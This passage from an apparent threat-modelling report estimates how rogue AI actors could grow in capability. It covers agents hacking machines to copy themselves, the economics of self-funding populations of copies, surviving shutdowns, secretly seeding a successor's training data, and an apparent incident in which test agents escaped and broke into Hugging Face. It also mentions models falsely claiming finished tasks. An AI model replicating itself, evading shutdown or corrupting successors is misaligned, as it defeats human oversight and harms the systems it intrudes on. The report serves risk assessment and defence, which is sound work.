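For an attacker, though, familiarity can be a real advantage. An agent that has spent two weeks in a company's network may know its naming conventions and its administrators' habits. If the next step is in the same network, that knowledge should count towards the growth term, even if it would be useless elsewhere. Wei and colleagues note that attackers can also gather information about a target and build a copy to practise on. The unseen tasks in a test should therefore resemble the earlier steps as closely as the pathway's later steps do.

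### A test at the start and end of a run

To measure how much an agent has learned, a tester can compare its performance with and without what it kept:

1. Before the run, score the agent on tasks that resemble the later step and that it won't encounter during the run. Explain the required answer format, so that learning the format doesn't count as growth.
2. Let the agent carry out realistic versions of the earlier steps, for as long as the actor would have.
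3. Save its notes, tools, scaffold and any new weights. Score it again on the same tasks, starting each task from the saved copy and discarding anything it learns during the test.
4. Restore the original agent and score it once more, with the same token budget.

As before, the growth term is the difference in log-odds, here between steps 3 and 4. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same kind of comparison but subtracts success rates instead of log-odds. That paper uses "stateful" for an agent that keeps its experience, whereas Wei and colleagues use the word for a target that can't be reset.

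Suppose an agent solves 20% of the tasks before the run, 40% afterwards with its memory and tools, and 21% once the tester has removed them. The growth term is ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.21 / 0.79), or about 0.9. The 20% and 21% should be close, because they come from the same agent in the same condition. If the score after removal is much higher than the score before the run, the tester may have missed something, such as a saved file or a change to the weights.

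With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for this growth term would run from about 0.3 to 1.5. That range includes the critical value in the four-step example, slightly above 0.5, so 100 tasks would be too few to settle the decision. With 400 tasks, the interval would be about 0.6 to 1.2, which is entirely above the critical value, so 400 would be enough. Both intervals are calculated as if the two scores were independent, and using the same tasks in both conditions should narrow them somewhat.

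The tester should repeat the whole run several times, because one run may happen to produce an excellent tool and another a harmful rule. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this uncertainty. The comparison score also varies, and *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages it over five runs without memory. If a score is 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite and the tester needs easier or harder tasks, respectively.

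Testers should report both scores as well as the difference. *Continual Learning Bench* found cases where an agent with memory seemed to gain only because the score of the agent without it had fallen to zero. The difference also doesn't show which mechanism caused the gain. To find out, testers can restore the original notes, tools and scaffold one at a time. Repeating step 3 after changing some detail of the environment, as Xu and colleagues did, would also be useful, since a defender might make a similar change.

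Suitable tasks are becoming easier to find. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists several benchmarks in which later tasks build on earlier ones, including LifelongAgentBench, which covers databases and operating systems. But developers may already have tuned their agents to these public benchmarks. A tester assessing a dangerous pathway would do better to write new tasks and keep them private.

The result covers everything the agent learned during the run. If the run contained three bootstrapping steps, adding 0.9 after each one would triple the measured growth. A tester who needs a separate value for each step can save a copy of the agent after every step and score all the copies on the same tasks.

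## Estimating growth from money, machines and copies

An AI actor with money can rent machines, run more copies of itself on them and use those copies to obtain more money. In tests, AI agents have done most of the technical parts of this loop, including breaking into another computer and installing a working copy there. There is much less evidence that they can earn enough to keep running. A self-funding population of copies grows only if each copy earns more than it costs to run and replace. Even then, growth may not make the actor more capable, because the copies may all fail at the same step.

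### The loop from money to copies

METR proposed an early version of this threat model in July 2023 and called it autonomous replication and adaptation. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR tested the necessary abilities with 12 separate tasks and didn't require the model to be able to escape from its developer. An actor whose weights are already public doesn't need to escape. METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

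*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to two conditions. An agent's expected revenue has to cover its operating costs, which include inference, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. New copies also have to start faster than anyone shuts the old ones down. An agent that meets only the first condition stops when its host switches it off, while one that meets both can survive the loss of any single machine.

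The evidence that agents can meet the first condition is weak. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects. A leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. If each project paid $100, such an agent would have to attempt 24 projects a day to earn $60, and clients would soon stop hiring it. Newer agents may do better, but Qu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and operating cost.

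One developer reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its model can run for about $1 an hour. An agent with that income, running 24 hours a day at that cost, would have less than $5 a day left over. Both figures are self-reported and come from different systems, and a second agent publishing another 2,000 posts might not earn as much.

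Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs only one profitable niche or occasional profitable periods. That may be enough for one agent to survive, but an agent needs a surplus to multiply.

### What tests of copying have measured

UK AISI's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to those machines. It tests them with 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that threshold in nine.

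Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at a simple identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected better image generation to help later models pass the identity check, so it may not remain a barrier.

These scores overstate the chance of success on a single attempt, because they allow ten. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten implies about a 7% chance on each. An actor that had to pass four such steps would succeed 6% of the time with ten attempts at each step, and once in 50,000 times with one attempt at each.

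*RepliBench* provides better evidence that a model can't replicate itself than that it can. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes every task could combine them. Low scores may not show a lack of ability either, because some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

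AISI measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5% to 60%, which equals more than three units of capability in the logistic model. This rise reflects newer models, so it belongs in the actor's starting profile.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the security lab Palisade Research, tested the technical steps together. Palisade instructed each agent to break into a second computer, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The GPT and Claude agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

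| Model carrying out the attack | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% (29 of 36) |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate across all runs was 7%. Leaving out refusals makes sense when estimating what a deliberate attacker could do, because the attacker could reword the request or retrain the model to comply.

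Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%, but the copy it installed was a Qwen model, so the 81% does not measure how fast Opus could multiply. Qwen would make the next attempt, and it scored 19% on this task. The drop from 81% to 19% is a growth term of about −2.9, although the two models used different scaffolds. An actor that escapes by installing a smaller public model may therefore gain copies while losing much of its skill.

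The copies could make further copies. When Palisade started from a machine that an agent had taken over, the larger Qwen model produced a second copy in 9% of runs, and a third in 6% of the runs that started from a second. The targets differed, so the falling percentages don't show that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. This was a single run, so it shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

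### What the tests supplied

Each test gave the agent something that a real actor would have to find, earn or defend. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a Qwen model succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it started with access to the target machine. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents a managed cluster of machines and ordinary goals, such as keeping a service running. More than half of the models tried to replicate, but starting another copy is a normal way to keep a busy service running, so this is weak evidence of whether a model would copy itself to escape control.

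| Test | What the agent received | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench* | Separate tasks and, where possible, simulated outside services | The whole loop in one run |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* | Access to the target machine | Obtaining the machine or the money for it |
| *Dive into the Agent Matrix* | A cluster with machines to spare | Obtaining resources |
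| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | The address of an undefended machine with one easy flaw and suitable chips | Finding machines, earning money and surviving a defender's response |

Palisade thinks finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A target must be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a graphics processor that has enough memory to run the model. Only a small share of internet servers have one.

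The time needed to make a copy matters much less than the supply of machines. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which Palisade compares with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another each hour for ten days, the number of copies would have 73 digits, but the machines would run out long before then. The same caution applies to the public simulator of a worst-case spread described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

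The length of the tasks that models can complete is another way to judge how far they are from real replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate that autonomous replication requires a model that can complete tasks lasting weeks. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's more recent figure, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tested in March 2026, is at least 16 hours.

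Better tests won't necessarily close all these gaps. A fully realistic test would release an agent that might spread beyond the researchers' control, and Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. The analyst has to fill in some of the missing numbers with assumptions and check how much the result depends on them.

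### When a population of copies grows

Suppose that all the copies pool their money and spend any surplus on starting new ones. The population's daily growth rate is then

growth = (R − C) / S − L,

where R is what a copy earns in a day, C is what it costs to run for a day, S is the cost of starting a new copy, and L is the share of copies lost each day.

In an invented example, a copy costs $240 to start and $48 a day to run, earns $60 a day, and 2% of copies are lost daily. Each copy's earnings leave $12 a day, which pays for a twentieth of a new copy. The population gains 5% a day and loses 2%, so it grows by 3% a day and doubles in about 23 days. The running cost is realistic for a small model. Palisade found that one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day.

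If each copy earned $52 a day instead of $60, it would still make $4 a day in profit, but the population would shrink. For the population to hold steady, each copy has to earn $52.80 a day, which covers its $48 running cost and $4.80 towards replacing lost copies. Qu and colleagues' first condition is therefore too weak to show that a population can last.

The table changes one number at a time and starts with ten copies:

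| Change to the example | Daily growth | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 143 |
| Earnings fall to $52 | −0.3% | 7 |
| Daily losses rise to 4% | 1.0% | 24 |
| Daily losses rise to 6% | −1.0% | 4 |
| Starting a copy costs $480 | 0.5% | 16 |
| Running a copy costs $36 | 8.0% | About 10,000 |

The estimated doubling time is very sensitive to earnings because it depends on the small difference between earnings and costs. The population would double in 13 days if earnings were 10% higher than in the example, and in 139 days if they were 10% lower. Current evidence isn't precise enough to estimate an agent's earnings to within 10%. An analyst can still use the formula to find the break-even point and ask whether the actor could plausibly stay above it.

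Growth also depends on whether the copies share one wallet or each keep their own, a distinction Qu and colleagues make. With separate wallets, a copy in the example needs 20 days to save $240, and it has only a 67% chance of lasting that long. If it doesn't, its savings are lost too. The population would then take 48 days to double, compared with 23 days with a shared wallet. A lineage that began with one copy would have about a 50% chance of dying out, while one that began with ten would have a chance of about one in 1,000. However, anyone who gains control of a shared wallet can stop every copy from paying its bills.

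An actor that steals computing power doesn't need to cover R, C and S. Its daily growth rate is the number of suitable machines each copy finds per day, multiplied by the chance of taking one over, minus L. With Palisade's 9% success rate for a second copy and daily losses of 2%, the population would shrink by 0.7% a day if each copy found one suitable machine a week, and grow by 7% a day if each found one a day. The tests measured the chance of success but not how many suitable machines an agent would find, so they don't establish whether the population would grow.

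### Falling returns and the defenders' response

The formula holds only if each new copy earns as much as the first. Copies of one model have the same skills, so they will tend to compete for the same work. If the available work in the example were worth $6,000 a day, each copy could earn $60 a day until there were 100 of them. Beyond that they would have to share the work, and growth would stop at about 114 copies, when each one's earnings had fallen to $52.80 a day.

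Rogue agents would also compete with other people's agents. Qu and colleagues expect agents to push down wages for standardised online work, reducing the agents' own income. A lawful company could run the same model for $48 a day and lose few copies to shutdowns. Competition between such companies would push the price of the work towards their costs. At a daily price between $48 and $52.80, these companies could cover their running costs while the rogue population shrank.

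A rogue actor may have sources of income that lawful competitors don't. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may drift towards illegal work because it pays better. But crime also attracts attention, which can increase the share of copies lost each day. In the example, every extra percentage point of daily losses adds $2.40 per copy to daily replacement costs, so crime helps the population grow only if it raises income by more than that.

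*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. The example suggests that shutdowns can still help, because the population shrinks whenever defenders remove more than 5% of it a day, even if they don't find every copy at once. Eliminating the population is harder, since at daily losses of 6%, 143 copies would take more than a year to fall to one.

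Qu and colleagues say that control by cloud providers, platforms and governments would affect how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. Their number may be what matters for a threat model. If a harm requires 1,000 copies, defenders can prevent it by keeping the population at 50. Defenders may also find the copies more easily as the population grows. If every additional 100 copies raised daily losses by one percentage point, growth in the example would stop at 300 copies, even if there were unlimited work.

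Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases of computing power, making fully automated participation in markets more expensive, and checking that customers in sensitive settings are human. In the formula, the first measure raises L, and the other two raise C or S, or reduce R. An analyst can enter each measure in the formula and compare its effect with its cost.

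An average loss rate can also hide whether copies are lost gradually or all at once. Suppose that instead of removing 2% of the copies each day, defenders had a 2% chance each day of shutting down all of them, for instance because every copy relied on one provider. Until that happened, the population would grow by 5% a day and take 47 days to go from ten copies to 100, but it would have only a 39% chance of lasting that long. If an actor's copies share a weakness, the analyst should model a complete shutdown separately, not as part of L.

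### When more copies make the actor more capable

Growth in the number of copies raises capability at some steps and not at others:

| What the step requires | Effect of having ten copies instead of one |
|---|---|
| An attempt that the actor can repeat and check | A 5% chance of success rises to as much as 40% |
| Work that divides into separate parts | The work takes as little as a tenth of the time |
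| One long task in which each action depends on the last | Little effect |
| A single chance at the target | Little effect |
| A skill that no copy has | No effect |

The figures in the first two rows are upper limits, because copies tend to fail at the same problems and need time to coordinate. In Palisade's tests, copies mostly kept the original's abilities but showed no sign of improving on them. The growth term from copying alone should therefore be zero for a step that needs more skill.

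The actor could instead give the extra machines to one agent as inference compute. The population in the example takes 78 days to grow tenfold, so in a 30-day pathway it would grow by a factor of 2.4, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude. At 1.5 per order of magnitude, the rate in AISI's hypothetical case, the growth term would be about 0.6. The same machines can't run additional copies at the same time, so counting both gains would overstate the actor's capability.

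The actor also has to choose between growing and pursuing the harm, because a copy isn't earning while it works on an attack. In the example, copies can spend at most 12% of their working time on the attack before the population starts to shrink. If they spent half their time on it, each would earn $30 a day but cost $48, and the actor would soon run out of money. An actor that could wait would do better to build up its population and savings before attacking. Defenders would have the whole growth period to notice it, but it might do nothing obviously harmful during that time.

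Human backers can pay for AI copies up front, so the copies don't have to earn the money first. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the experts it spoke to were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about agents spreading on their own. At the example's prices, and ignoring losses, the $1 million that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate would start 219 copies and run them for 90 days, even if they earned nothing. The self-funding population would have only 143 copies after 90 days. If a threat model includes a backer with that much money, its result probably depends more on the starting profile than on how fast the copies can multiply.

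## Estimating growth through successor models

An AI system can also raise the capability available later in a pathway by helping to build the next model. This already happens in a limited form inside AI companies, where AI tools speed up the work of people who train new models. There is little evidence yet that a system could build a stronger successor alone, on stolen or rented machines. The successor also may not pursue the same harm, a problem that doesn't arise when capability grows through money or tools.

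### Inside a developer and alone

Developers make a language model by gathering text, selecting the useful part, training the model and testing it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes how existing models can take over parts of each step. In the DCLM project, for example, researchers used models to filter web text. A small model trained on the filtered text reached its score on a knowledge test with 40% less computing power than the best earlier method, which is about a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency.

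*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity algorithmic efficiency. It rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability.

An actor inside a developer can work on efficiency with the company's machines and data, and human researchers correct its mistakes. But the company would have built a successor anyway, so the growth term should include only what the actor adds. If AI tools only bring the next model forward by two months, the analyst can keep the growth term unchanged and raise the starting profile for pathways that begin after that model arrives.

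An actor working alone has to supply the compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model. At that ratio, an actor with $1 million for a final training run would need another $9 million to find out what to train. It could save most of this by retraining an existing model, as Wei and colleagues' attacker did in under an hour, but the gain in capability would probably be much smaller.

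| | Inside a developer | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The company's | Stolen, or rented with the actor's own money |
| Human help | Researchers set the direction and correct mistakes | None |
| What the actor adds | An earlier successor, or a hidden change to it | The whole successor |
| Most relevant evidence | How much AI speeds up research overall | What AI can finish without help |

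### The returns equation

Economists often describe research progress with an equation that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies to AI. It can be written as

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the AI's efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

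Small changes in λ matter because the possible increase in labour is so large. Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft estimate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). If λ were 0.7, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 126 times faster.

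Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of machines. When its efficiency doubles, the same machines do twice as much research, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With β = 1, that factor is 0.87 when λ = 1.2, so progress speeds up, and 1.23 when λ = 0.7, so progress slows down. The usual version of the model limits λ to at most 1, but the factor depends only on the difference between the exponents, so λ = 1 with β = 0.8 also gives 0.87.

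The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days:

| Each doubling takes | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 times as long as the last | 263 days | 579 days |
| As long as the last | 300 days | 1,000 days |
| 1.23 times as long as the last | 375 days | 3,028 days |

Public debate about an "intelligence explosion" mostly concerns the last column. A harm pathway that lasts a few months would end before the three cases differed much. For such a pathway, the analyst should focus mainly on estimating how long the first doubling would take, since halving that time halves every figure in the table.

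With a factor of 0.87, the equation also implies that efficiency would become infinite after about 773 days, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the problem to the assumption that every improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, somebody has to design, train and start using each new system, which takes a period the paper calls the generation time. Efficiency can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay, and also allows for part of each gain to be lost before it feeds back into research.

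The generation time also limits how many successors can appear along a pathway. If each one takes four months, a six-month pathway has room for one. Large developers may be faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Those projects may have overlapped, so the generation time could be longer than the gaps between their completion dates.

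The analyst can convert efficiency gains into capability gains using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* credits the index's publisher with a rule of thumb that a five-point gain roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Doubling efficiency would therefore nearly double the task length.

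For a particular step, a better estimate is the difference in log-odds between the developer's last two models when both are tested on it with the same token budget. In AISI's simulated corporate network, switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview improved performance about as much as using ten times the tokens. At the rate in AISI's hypothetical case, that would be a growth term of about 1.5.

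### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is compute for experiments. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but they still have to train models to find out which changes work.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on AI labour and experiments, so that effort is the square root of their product. If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by only 41%. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the factor then rises from 0.87 to 1.23, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. The real balance is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

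A shortage of training compute would hold back a lone actor in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in initial training has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. At those rates, efficiency doubles in about nine months for the largest models and about 20 months for small ones. An actor with a few rented machines may gain little from a discovery that helps only in a very large training run.

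Progress can also come in spurts. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually take up most of the time and cost. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so even a perfect rewrite could only double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging ones. A rapid gain in one month is therefore weak evidence for a similar gain in the next.

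Finally, the equation uses a single measure of ability, but a successor's gains, like those from a rewritten scaffold, may not carry over to every kind of step. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mainly in work a computer can easily check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if developers added no more staff or computing power. In their model, this requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

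Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in engineers' productivity at about 9% per point of model score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, so the feedback loop was probably weaker than this estimate implies. But they expect the return per point to rise, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

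Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak would mean the 16 points made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Different levels of trust in the engineers could therefore explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain.

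Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speed-up were below two. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the company put it at at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR arrived at a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

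METR's report is the best outside evidence so far, but other researchers can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae reports that METR also has doubts about the measurement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises the company's analysis within weeks.

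A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then improved no further as a research assistant, the pace would rise once and later fall back as ideas became harder to find. To distinguish this one-time rise from a self-sustaining loop, a developer would have to hold staff and compute constant, and no leading developer is likely to do that. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

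The pace is still useful for a threat model. At 1.9 times the old rate, six months now produce about as much progress as 11 months did before. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI those six months would produce about seven months of progress at the old rate. AI research assistance would therefore add roughly four months of such progress to a six-month pathway inside Anthropic.

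Companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does, which need more caution. According to InfoCom, Anthropic reported that its systems carried out 26% of its AI research and development with only general supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Its *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code. Neither figure measures how much faster progress became, because AI may do the easiest part of the work. METR's interviews show how far such measures can diverge. Staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole had sped up about twofold.

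### What AI researchers can do without help

The twofold acceleration comes mostly from AI working with people. An actor alone with stolen machines would not have human help, so the analyst needs evidence about AI working without it.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work. Naam cites data from OpenAI's report on how often its models needed intervention. The models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate was about 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. In METR's software tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks.

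An agent with an 86% chance of success on each short task would complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time if it had only one attempt at each. The real chance could be much higher, because an agent can often see that an experiment has failed and try again. Researchers may also have stepped in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded without help. Naam says the research tasks and METR's tests aren't directly comparable.

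OpenAI's figures also stop in July. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, so July's success rates may already be out of date.

Two independent studies also found limits. One of them, *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), drew lessons from four autonomous research attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study found weaknesses both in judging which ideas were worth pursuing and in carrying them out.

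METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Earlier entrants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% gain. Each AI model started from a well-optimised program and could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

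In his summary of METR's later report, McCandlish likewise writes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For an actor working alone over a few months, an analyst could reasonably set the growth term for a completely new model close to zero today, and measure the gain from retraining an existing model separately. That estimate may soon be out of date, because METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028.

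### Is the successor the same threat actor?

Many accounts of self-improvement assume that one agent becomes stronger. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued in 2012 that a machine would have a reason to improve itself, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability.

But a successor is a different model, with new weights and possibly different goals. If an AI system wants a particular outcome but, like human developers, can't be sure what a new model will aim for, building a successor may defeat its purpose. An AI system that understood this might refuse to help build one, or might grow only in ways that don't change its weights, such as using better tools or running more copies.

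How strong this reason is depends on how badly the actor needs the extra capability. Let p be its chance of achieving the goal by itself, p′ the successor's chance, and q the chance that the successor pursues the same goal. If a successor with other goals would be no worse for the actor than simple failure, building one makes sense when q × p′ is greater than p. With a growth term of 1.5, the minimum q is:

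| Actor's own chance (p) | Successor's chance (p′) | Minimum chance of a shared goal (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 82% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% |

An actor that will probably succeed anyway has good reason not to risk creating a successor, but one that faces a nearly impossible step should take the risk even if the successor will probably have different goals. The argument is therefore weakest for the pathways that an analyst might have closed because the last step was too hard. If a successor with different goals would oppose the actor, the minimum q would be higher than in the table.

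A developer may replace an AI actor inside the company whether or not it cooperates, in which case refusing wouldn't preserve the actor's goals. It would do better to influence its successor, perhaps by secretly adding examples of its own preferences to the training data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. Such an actor doesn't need stolen machines, because the company pays for the training.

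An actor could also make small changes and check after each one whether its goals have survived. Light retraining may leave them mostly intact, though small shifts can add up over many rounds. The blogger engineering87 (2026) argues in *When AI Builds Itself* that repeated self-improvement passes on errors as well as gains, and considers this more worrying than the speed of improvement.

The argument for restraint also applies only to a system that has lasting goals and considers what will happen to them. A model that does research because a company assigned the work may never think about whether its goals will carry over to a successor. If a criminal group directs the system, the goal belongs to the group, which can give the successor the same instructions.

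This reasoning is about what a goal-directed system would do, and there is little direct evidence of what real systems do when they can shape a successor. A threat model shouldn't rely on the predecessor's restraint as a safeguard or assume that the successor will continue the plan.

### Modelling the handover

The handover is a separate step in the model, with its own chance of failure. The analyst has to estimate the chance that someone builds and starts the successor without the defenders intervening, and then the chance that the successor pursues the same harm. The pathway continues, with the growth term added, only if both happen.

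Suppose the final step has a 4.7% chance of success without a successor and 18% with one. If the actor has a 30% chance of getting the successor built and running, and the successor has a 50% chance of sharing its aim, the route through the successor succeeds 2.7% of the time, less often than a direct attempt. An analyst who just added 1.5 to the actor's capability would get 18%, nearly seven times the correct figure.

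The successor doesn't automatically inherit the predecessor's money, passwords or stolen machines. If it runs on the developer's systems while the predecessor's resources are outside, the two would have to communicate, which gives defenders another chance to notice. The analyst should therefore reset the access and resources in the profile at the handover and carry over only what the successor could reach.

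If the successor has different aims, the pathway ends for the original actor, but the successor may still be dangerous. It needs its own threat model, with its measured ability as the starting profile. So does a successor that people build without interference from any AI system. When the successor is built inside a developer, the company can test it before giving it the old model's access, so the handover is also a good place to stop the pathway. No outsider would run such a test on a lone actor's successor.

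When a group of people directs the system throughout, the analyst can treat the group as the threat actor and the new model as an improved tool. The chance of a shared aim is then close to 1, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the group can obtain or train the stronger model. For most groups, waiting for a developer to release one would be cheaper than building one.

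## Testing the model against the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents started as isolated runs without internet access, but less than four days later hundreds of them were taking part in the attack. The incident is a useful test of a threat model in which capability can change, because by the fourth day the agents could do things that none of them could do on the first. There is little sign that any single agent became more skilled, and most of the growth in capability came from agents sharing what they found.

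Two reports published on 26 August describe the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI's own technical report covers the access the agents gained and earlier events going back to April. OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

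### What the agents had at each date

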